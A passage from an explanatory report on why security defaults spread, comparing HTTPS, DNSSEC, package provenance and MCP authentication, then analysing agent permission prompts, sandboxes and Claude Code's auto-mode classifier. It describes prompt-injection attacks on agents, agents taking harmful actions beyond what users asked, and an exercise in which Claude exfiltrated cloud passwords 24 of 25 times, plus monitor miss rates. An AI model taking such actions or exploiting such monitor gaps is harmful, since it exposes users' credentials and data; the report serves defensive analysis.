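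Upkeep is also a burden. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (2026), by Ramil Mastiyev, explains that domain owners have to replace two kinds of signing key. Replacing one kind requires a matching change at the registry, and bad timing can take the whole domain offline. In Mastiyev's sample of 905 domains, 33.8% of government domains outside the US mandate used DNSSEC, compared with 20.4% for the largest cloud companies and 2.9% for sports brands. The sample was not random, but it suggests that a lack of technical skill is not the main obstacle.

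DNSSEC adoption figures vary enormously with what people count:

| What the figure counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Validation by resolvers | 36% | 2025 |
| Domains with a complete signed link to their registry | 7% | 2025 |
| Queries that reach a signed domain | 9.90% | July–September 2026 |
| Queries validated end to end | 0.57% | July–September 2026 |

APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) provides the first two figures. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) provides the others, using data from Cloudflare's public resolver. An internet provider can raise the first figure for all its customers by changing one resolver, but raising the second requires a decision about each domain. The last figure probably understates the protection, because Cloudflare's resolver checks signatures even when the user's device does not request them.

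After almost thirty years, nobody has made free DNSSEC software the default, although an equivalent of Let's Encrypt's automation exists. Registries for several country domains, including Switzerland's .ch and Sweden's .se, already update the signed links automatically. The registry for .com, which has 42% of the world's domains, needs ICANN's approval to do the same. The engineers who want that approval have now published common guidelines for it.

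### Provenance for software packages

An operator that downloads a free agent runtime also has to trust that no one tampered with it between the published source code and the finished file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which Google proposed in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains, defines increasingly strict safeguards against such tampering. At the first build level, the developer provides provenance, a record of how the file was built. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs that record. The third makes it harder for builds to interfere with one another or forge provenance.

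Package registries, where developers publish code for others to install, are best placed to set the default here. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, introduced provenance in April 2023. By that autumn about 3,800 projects had adopted it, fewer than 0.2% of the more than two million packages on npm. People had downloaded versions with provenance more than 500 million times, but the ordinary install command did not require provenance, and a download did not mean that anyone had looked at it.

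PyPI, the Python package registry, did better because its standard publishing tool for GitHub began creating signed attestations automatically for projects that had switched to a newer login method. According to PyPI's review of 2025, 17% of that year's uploads had attestations. Because this is a share of uploads, a project that releases daily counts far more than one that releases yearly.

Adoption can take much more work for developers who use other build systems. Tamanna and colleagues (2024) studied 1,523 discussions of SLSA across 233 software projects and found that complex implementation was a major obstacle.

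The benefit of provenance also depends on whether the people installing packages require it. If a thief steals a maintainer's password and publishes a poisoned version without provenance, an installer that accepts packages with or without it will still accept the poisoned one. A browser that displayed encrypted and unencrypted pages identically would have had the same problem. Provenance also shows only where a file came from, so a malicious program can have a valid record.

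### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that 68 software makers had signed its voluntary Secure by Design pledge. By 2025, more than 300 had signed. Signatories promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication (which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password), fewer default passwords, and better reporting of flaws.

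Only some of these goals involve changing a default, but those produced the clearest results. Amazon's cloud business said more than 750,000 of its most powerful customer accounts turned on multi-factor authentication between April and October 2024, as it phased in a requirement to do so. Microsoft finished rolling out the same requirement for sign-ins to its Azure management portal in March 2025. These results measure installation, but the added step is a real barrier to an attacker with a stolen password.

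The pledge may have caused little of this change. Amazon had announced its requirement in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed. Signatories could also choose how to demonstrate progress, so their reports can't be combined into a common before-and-after figure. The three hundred signatures suggest that signing was easy. Estimating the pledge's effect would require comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, using the same measure for both.

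### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The closest recent test for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them to tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it spread quickly. By December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits, many presumably by automated build systems, and over 10,000 active public servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "look up a customer" or "create a payment", to an agent's client software.

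The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not require authentication, because its designers built it mainly for local tools. A revision in March 2025 adopted OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Later revisions made the rules stricter. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have adopted the changes. The rules also apply only to servers that choose to offer authorisation, so a server can comply with the protocol and still let anyone in.

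*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers had no authentication. Another 29.00% used static keys, which are fixed secrets that work for whoever holds them, and 30.45% used OAuth. To find the servers, the team collected 28,715 candidate addresses from internet search engines for security researchers, then sent each a greeting that only an MCP server should answer properly.

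Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, reported on 2 December that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, a higher share than in the earlier count. The two counts used different lists of servers, so they do not show that security worsened between May and December. They suggest that roughly half of public servers require no authentication, two years after MCP's release and more than a year and a half after it adopted OAuth. Such scans miss servers inside company networks.

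Some servers can reasonably be left open, such as one that provides weather forecasts. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), based on a scan in April, found about 90 services advertising tools with names like "run_command", and nine that appeared to process payments. If the accounts agent's payment tool were on an open server, a thief could call it directly and bypass every guardrail around the agent, without having to plant an instruction in an email.

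Censys also found that 89.4% of services reported the March 2025 version of the protocol, which introduced OAuth. This doesn't show how many services use OAuth, because a service can run that version with authorisation switched off. The figure also may not measure which version operators prefer, because an MCP server is supposed to use the version a client requests if it supports it, and the scanner was the client.

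Even fewer servers use OAuth correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common flaws involved dynamic registration, which lets client software register itself with a server that has no record of it. This is convenient when users may connect with any of dozens of agents, but a carelessly built server can give a victim's access to an attacker's program. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account.

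The 119 servers were not a random sample, because the researchers could test only servers with dynamic registration and had to leave out 316 that companies protected with strict access controls. Those excluded servers may well be better run. Even so, the finding suggests that the 30.45% of servers that use OAuth can't be counted as safe for that reason alone.

Surveys can also overstate risk. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, describes a July study in which existing scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers risky, a result the study reported as unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The dataset in Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* is more useful for assessing whether a particular server is safe. It checks 39 well-known servers against 23 specific requirements and dates each observation.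 As of early November, it had entries for about two-thirds of the combinations of server and requirement.

Adding OAuth takes developers work, and much of the benefit goes to the people whose accounts and records are accessible through the server. Static credentials were an easier option. Astrix (2025), a security company that surveyed the code of MCP servers, found that most servers required credentials and that these were mostly static. Marketplaces could have required authentication for listing, but The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that researchers at OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 listed servers.

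In its July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) brought authorisation closer to the way companies already use OAuth, which should make it less work to implement. It also introduced a formal policy for retiring old features. This policy could matter more in the long run because it lets the maintainers withdraw unsafe options gradually, without breaking everyone's tools at once.

### Documented safeguards and frontier frameworks

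Agent developers have been even slower to publish evidence about their safeguards. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. Only four had safety documentation specific to the agent rather than to the model inside it. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and none from outside testers for 23.

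These figures count what developers disclosed, and a developer may have an excellent sandbox it never describes or a poor one it documents well. But an operator choosing an accounts agent has to rely on public information, and most of these agents had little. An earlier edition of the index covered 67 agents and found a formal safety policy for about a fifth of them. The selection rules changed between editions, so the difference in results does not show a trend.

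Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks from its most capable models would be intolerable and how it would keep below those limits. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep below them. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, 60% of the 20 signatories.

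That is a respectable result for a voluntary promise, especially one with a deadline that outsiders could check. But a company can weaken its framework and still be counted as having one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its strongest promise, which was to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, arguing that stopping alone would not help if less careful competitors carried on. It still had a published framework, so the number of companies with frameworks would not have changed.

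Anthropic's argument is serious, and it applies to every framework that burdens the company following it but benefits everyone. A developer that pauses for six months might lose customers to one that does not, which did not happen to websites that adopted HTTPS. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it leaves much of the content to them.

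### The cases compared

| Framework | Who could set the default | Cost of adopting | Who gained | Newest figure and what it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Browser makers and website hosts | Very low after automation | Site owners and visitors | 98.60% of human web requests (2026): use |
| DNSSEC | Registries, DNS hosts and resolver operators, each for one part | Continuing upkeep and a risk of outages | Mostly people other than those who pay | 0.57% of queries validated end to end (July–September 2026): use |
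| Package provenance | Registries and build services | Low with supported tools, higher elsewhere | Users, if they check it | 17% of PyPI uploads (2025): supply by developers |
| Secure by Design pledge | Each software maker | Low to sign, variable to carry out | Mostly customers | More than 300 companies (2025): signatures |
| MCP authorisation | Client makers, marketplaces and the protocol's maintainers | Moderate development work | People whose accounts and data are behind the server | 47% of 8,774 remote servers with some authentication (December 2026): installation |
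| Agent safety documentation | Agent developers | Staff time and exposure to criticism | Buyers and outside researchers | 4 of 30 agents (February 2026): disclosure |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Model developers | Low to publish, potentially very high to follow | Mostly the public | 12 of 20 signatories (December 2025): publication |

All four technical frameworks in the table were open and had free software, but only HTTPS came close to universal use. Seven cases are not enough to isolate a cause, though the pattern fits an explanation based on defaults better than one based on quality or price. Browser makers and hosts could act on HTTPS on behalf of people who would never have read a specification, while no one was in a position to do the same for DNSSEC, despite its good free tools.

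The features of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that make agents more capable spread within months, but its access control is optional, and about half of public servers don't use it. Both benefited equally from being open, so openness cannot explain the difference in adoption.

### Who could act as the browser makers for agents

Browser makers had three advantages: they sat between users and every website, there were only a few of them, and they could tighten a default in an ordinary update. For agents, the companies closest to that position are those that make the harnesses and apps people use, such as Anthropic (Claude Code), OpenAI (Codex and ChatGPT) and Microsoft (Copilot). Any of them could start every agent inside a sandbox, or refuse to send private data to an unauthenticated MCP server, and most of their users would never change the setting.

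Google is adding agents to Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, names planted instructions as the main new threat to agents that browse, so Chrome limits which sites an agent may read from and act on during a task. Other browser makers have been less careful. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks that leaked data from one site to another in several agentic browsers, much like attacks that web developers had spent years learning to prevent.

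NVIDIA's position is weaker than its browser analogy implies. The OpenShell runtime wraps around harnesses such as Claude Code and Cursor, so someone has to choose to add it. In that respect, it is more like a sandbox that a browser maker could adopt than like a browser. NVIDIA can influence the default on its own hardware, and cloud providers could include OpenShell in their agent services. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which control some of the most important harnesses, were not early members of NVIDIA's alliance.

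The analogy also has a technical limit. Browsers can apply roughly the same rule to everyone, which is that a page from one site may not read data from another. The rule rarely needs adjusting because most pages have no reason to read someone's bank balance. The accounts agent, however, has to carry information from a mailbox to a payment service, so isolating the two completely would stop it from working. A harness maker can block access to unrelated files and unknown websites for every customer, but it can't know which supplier records this wholesaler's agent should be allowed to edit.

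Warnings will not transfer well either. Chrome can show a warning and let the user decide whether to continue because someone is usually looking at the screen. Nobody is watching an agent that pays invoices overnight, so its harness has to refuse the connection or queue it until morning.

The analogy therefore helps show where to put the common protections, but it is a poor basis for predicting that they will spread once the code is free. Web encryption spread because well-placed companies kept pushing for it, in steps small enough for users to tolerate. Harness makers could do the same for MCP by first labelling servers that lack authentication, then asking users before an agent sends those servers private data, and finally blocking the servers by default.

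The right time for each step depends on the share of agents' requests that go to servers without authentication, which the surveys do not measure. If half of all servers lack authentication, blocking them would inconvenience very few people if they receive only 1% of requests, but at 40% users would turn the block off or switch products. For more than a decade, Google published the share of Chrome visits that used HTTPS, which let everyone see when the web was ready for a stricter default. Harness makers could similarly publish the share of tool calls that go to servers without authentication.

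## Why operators leave available controls off

Harness makers can switch on a safeguard for everyone, but users can often switch it off. For a long time Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default for permission before it ran most commands or changed a file. These prompts were free, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

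An operator can have a sound financial reason to leave an available control off, as the wholesaler did when its suppliers would have borne most of the losses.

### When a control pays for the operator

Suppose a control costs $50,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $10 million loss that year by two percentage points. The harm it avoids, on average, is:

0.02 × $10 million = $200,000

Society as a whole comes out $150,000 ahead. But if the operator would bear only a fifth of the loss, and its customers and suppliers the rest, the control is worth $40,000 to the operator and costs $50,000. An operator that considers only its own accounts will install a control when:

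s × Δp × L > c

Here *s* is the operator's share of the loss, *Δp* is the reduction in the probability of the loss, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost of the control. In the example, a shortfall of $10,000 for the operator costs society $150,000. Fairly small changes can close or widen the gap.

| Change to the example | Worth to the operator | Cost to the operator | Does the operator install it? |
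|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $50,000 | No |
| The operator's share of the loss rises to 30% | $60,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| A ready-made policy saves $15,000 of labour | $40,000 | $35,000 | Yes |
| The control blocks useful work worth $20,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 | No |
| The operator believes it prevents only half as much | $20,000 | $50,000 | No |

Liability law and insurance are the main ways to make operators bear a larger share of any losses. Engineers can make controls less expensive and reduce the staff time, delays and blocked work that come with them. Auditors can give operators evidence that a control works, since buyers have good reason to doubt one that nobody has tested.

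Inside a company, a developer who waits for a permission prompt loses their own time, while a leaked customer database mostly harms the employer and the customers. The developer's share of that harm may be close to zero, so even a few seconds' wait can seem too long.

Of course, many operators never do this sum and simply keep whichever setting a control came with.

### Delay and computing cost

Permission prompts take time even when the answer is always yes. A developer who answers 100 a day at ten seconds each spends about 17 minutes a day on them, which costs roughly $6,100 a year at $100 an hour. For a team of eight, the cost is about $49,000 a year, nearly the full price of the control in the example.

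A sandbox can remove most of that cost, because commands that stay within its limits need no approval. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in October 2025 that lets the agent's commands change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. For the team of eight, the same reduction would lower the yearly cost to about $8,000. The sandbox would also stop some actions that a tired developer might have approved.

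Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, which saves the user time but requires more computing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the design limits the extra computing. Reading a file or editing one inside the project skips the classifier. Riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, first go through a quick filter that produces a single token meaning "block" or "allow", and only the actions it flags go on to slower reasoning. The second pass can reuse most of the computation from the first because their prompts are almost identical.

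Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned users that the mode might slightly affect cost and delay. In August the company stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers for the classifier's tokens, which leaves them with only the delay.

Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine but still runs the agent's code inside it. The agent could then help the user fix a failed start, and Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

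Isolation also hid the agent from customers' security teams, whose monitoring software could not detect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not live monitoring. A company that requires live monitoring on every computer might reasonably turn down the isolated agent, so one control can be a reason to leave another off.

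### Blocked work

In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, auto mode's quick filter flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a session with 200 harmless calls would have 17 mistaken blocks, enough that most people would go back to skipping permissions. The second pass cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%, or less than one mistaken block in such a session on average.

Mistaken blocks also matter less if the agent can keep working. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It stops for the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

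Adding the second pass to the filter raised the classifier's miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

A more lenient control can protect more people than a strict one if fewer users switch it off. Suppose 40% of users would tolerate the strict filter and 90% would tolerate the full system, which is more lenient. The strict filter would then stop about 37% of harmful actions across all users, and the full system about 75%. The tolerance figures are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones and use them to choose its threshold.

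Some customers' experience fits this reasoning. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure does not separate correct refusals from false alarms.

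Anthropic also found that auto mode users in companies complete about 25% more code changes. But these users adopted the mode early and may already have been more productive.

### The labour of writing policies

Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs wider network access breaks the isolation. It also takes work to set up. When the sandbox came out, users had to turn it on with a command, and Linux users have to install two other packages first, according to Anthropic's documentation. An engineer can do this easily, but the wholesaler with twelve employees may have nobody who knows how.

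People who get tired of approval prompts also write very broad rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% with rules such as "allow anything that starts with Python". The second kind is nearly as permissive, because an agent that can run any Python program can use one to delete files or upload them.

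Ready-made policies are a good answer to both problems. Auto mode comes with more than 20 rules about what to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside and disabling logs. By default, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in. While it is on, it also suspends the very broad rules that users wrote earlier. Garner Health, a health company, switched it on for all 550 employees through a central setting, so its staff no longer depend on hand-written lists of permitted commands. This is evidence that ready-made rules are easy to deploy, but it doesn't show that they suit every team.

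The seller of the accounts agent could likewise supply a standard policy, leaving the wholesaler to fill in the addresses of its own services. The wholesaler would still have to decide who may approve a supplier's new account, because that depends on whom the wholesaler trusts.

### Approvals that people give without reading

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts by Anthropic's March figure and 97% by its August figure. They may have read the prompts and still approved nearly all of them, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read some requests critically, though they may have rejected a plan for being bad software rather than for being dangerous.

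Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

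Adding the approval step to auto mode as a second layer would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so 110 would have got past both. The joint miss rate would have been 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for auto mode alone.

The testers were not working on their own code and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted to make the default. But even developers three times as attentive would have caught only about 41% of the commands.

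Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and the flagged sessions were not typical.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions, and the clearest evidence for automatic review came from a competitor's product. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review. No attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so auto mode could hardly have made a difference.

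It would help if the accounts agent asked for approval much less often. If the runtime and the payment service handle matched invoices, the finance manager might see two requests a week, both about changes of bank details, instead of forty a day. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The reviewer also needs to understand the request. Anthropic did not rely on approvals in Cowork because a typical user there can't be expected to judge a shell command.

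Operators still need a sandbox when they use automatic review. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to copy out cloud passwords, and the employee ran it. In 25 repetitions, Claude sent the passwords out 24 times. A classifier that compares the agent's actions with its user's instructions would not flag the theft, because the instruction came from the user. A limit on which files the agent can read or which servers it can contact would still have stopped it.

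### Different defaults on different interfaces

The same model can have different safeguards depending on how people reach it. An application programming interface (API) lets an operator's software send text to a model and receive its output. The operator supplies the instructions, tools and harness. The model's safety training still applies through an API, but protections built into the provider's own app do not.

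This difference became part of a dispute before the US midterm elections. NPR's McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and the rate for Claude was one in three.

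Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of their work through an API. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar. If so, missing safeguards explain little of the error rate. Even if Anthropic's explanation were correct, it would not be very reassuring, because operators can build voter information services on the same API.

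Anthropic had also recently changed the default instructions on its own website to improve Claude's responses to people who ask for voting advice. Operators using the API have to write their own instructions, and may not know about the change.

In the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), researchers who had tested election answers through developer interfaces (APIs) already noted that these do not always match the chatbots' answers. APIs are still tempting because large studies need more answers than testers can collect by hand. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, puts the latest study at 151,872 answers. Providers could publish a list of the safeguards active on each interface. Testers could then ask the API and the chatbot the same sample of questions on the same day and publish the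 difference.

It would be better still to turn the same safeguards on everywhere and let operators switch them off deliberately. Auto mode's rollout shows why providers hesitate to do this. In August, Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers but left it optional for Enterprise customers, the API and other companies' cloud services, to give administrators time to review the change. When nobody is there to answer a question, auto mode ends the process after repeated refusals, so an operator could find in the morning that an important overnight job had stopped.

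Anthropic planned to extend the default to these customers within about a month. In late October it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the change. So the operators who build products for other people were among the last to get the safer default.

### Open-weight models outside the architecture

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a very large file of numbers. A program combines those numbers with the user's text to calculate the next token, then repeats the process. The calculation doesn't require a sandbox, a policy check or a log. The provider's classifiers stay on its own servers, and it can't cut off an abuser by closing an account. The user decides whether to add guardrails and can also retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

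Many operators who leave controls off have no bad intentions and just run what they downloaded. Software for running open models could start them with a guardrail on and keep their tools inside a sandbox, and cloud companies that host open models could do the same. Website hosts spread encryption to small businesses in much this way, which is encouraging, though guardrails, unlike encryption certificates, sometimes interfere with an operator's work.

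Lowering the cost of a control cannot persuade attackers to install it, because they profit from the loss it would prevent. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, which security teams originally built to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

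Resellers give attackers another source of cheap AI even without open models. A provider can still run classifiers on resold access, but if it closes an account, the attacker can move to another reseller.

Defenders therefore have to protect the systems that attackers target. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warns that this may change. Its conclusion about good practice rests on reported incidents rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits the way these controls work. A payment service that pays only accounts already on file will refuse to pay a thief's new account, whether the request comes from a hijacked accounting agent or from an unguarded model on the thief's own computer.

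### Dependence on one vendor

Operators may also leave controls off because they fear being locked in to one supplier. OpenShell is open source, so anyone can inspect or change its code, or maintain a copy if NVIDIA stops maintaining it. The Sentry watchdog, however, needs NVIDIA's BlueField-4 hardware. A company with other equipment would have to buy that hardware or rent from a cloud provider that has it.

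The cost-and-benefit model can include the risk of having to leave a vendor. The control is worth $40,000 to the operator, and a ready-made policy has cut its cost to $35,000, so the operator would install it. But if there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the operator will have to leave the vendor, and moving would cost $100,000, the expected cost rises by $10,000 to $45,000. That is more than the control is worth, so the operator leaves it off.

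Open code reduces this burden but does not eliminate it. A policy in OpenShell's format will not run on another product until someone translates it, and the translator may make mistakes. If many operators rely on one runtime, a single flaw in it could expose them all.

A reference architecture can help by specifying what the watchdog must do instead of naming a product. It might require a component that can cut an agent's connections and that keeps working after the agent takes over its own server. Sentry could meet that requirement. Another company's network hardware or an ordinary separate machine perhaps could too, though it might react more slowly. NIST's zero trust project gives some reason for optimism, since its participants built working versions of one architecture from commercial products.

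A tester could check whether the same is possible for agents by translating the accounts agent's policy for a second runtime, sending both the same requests and comparing what each refuses. Until then, an operator can limit its dependence on NVIDIA's hardware by keeping the essential rules in the runtime and the payment service, and treating Sentry as an extra. If the operator later switched hardware, it would lose Sentry's fast quarantine but keep the rule against changing a supplier's bank details.
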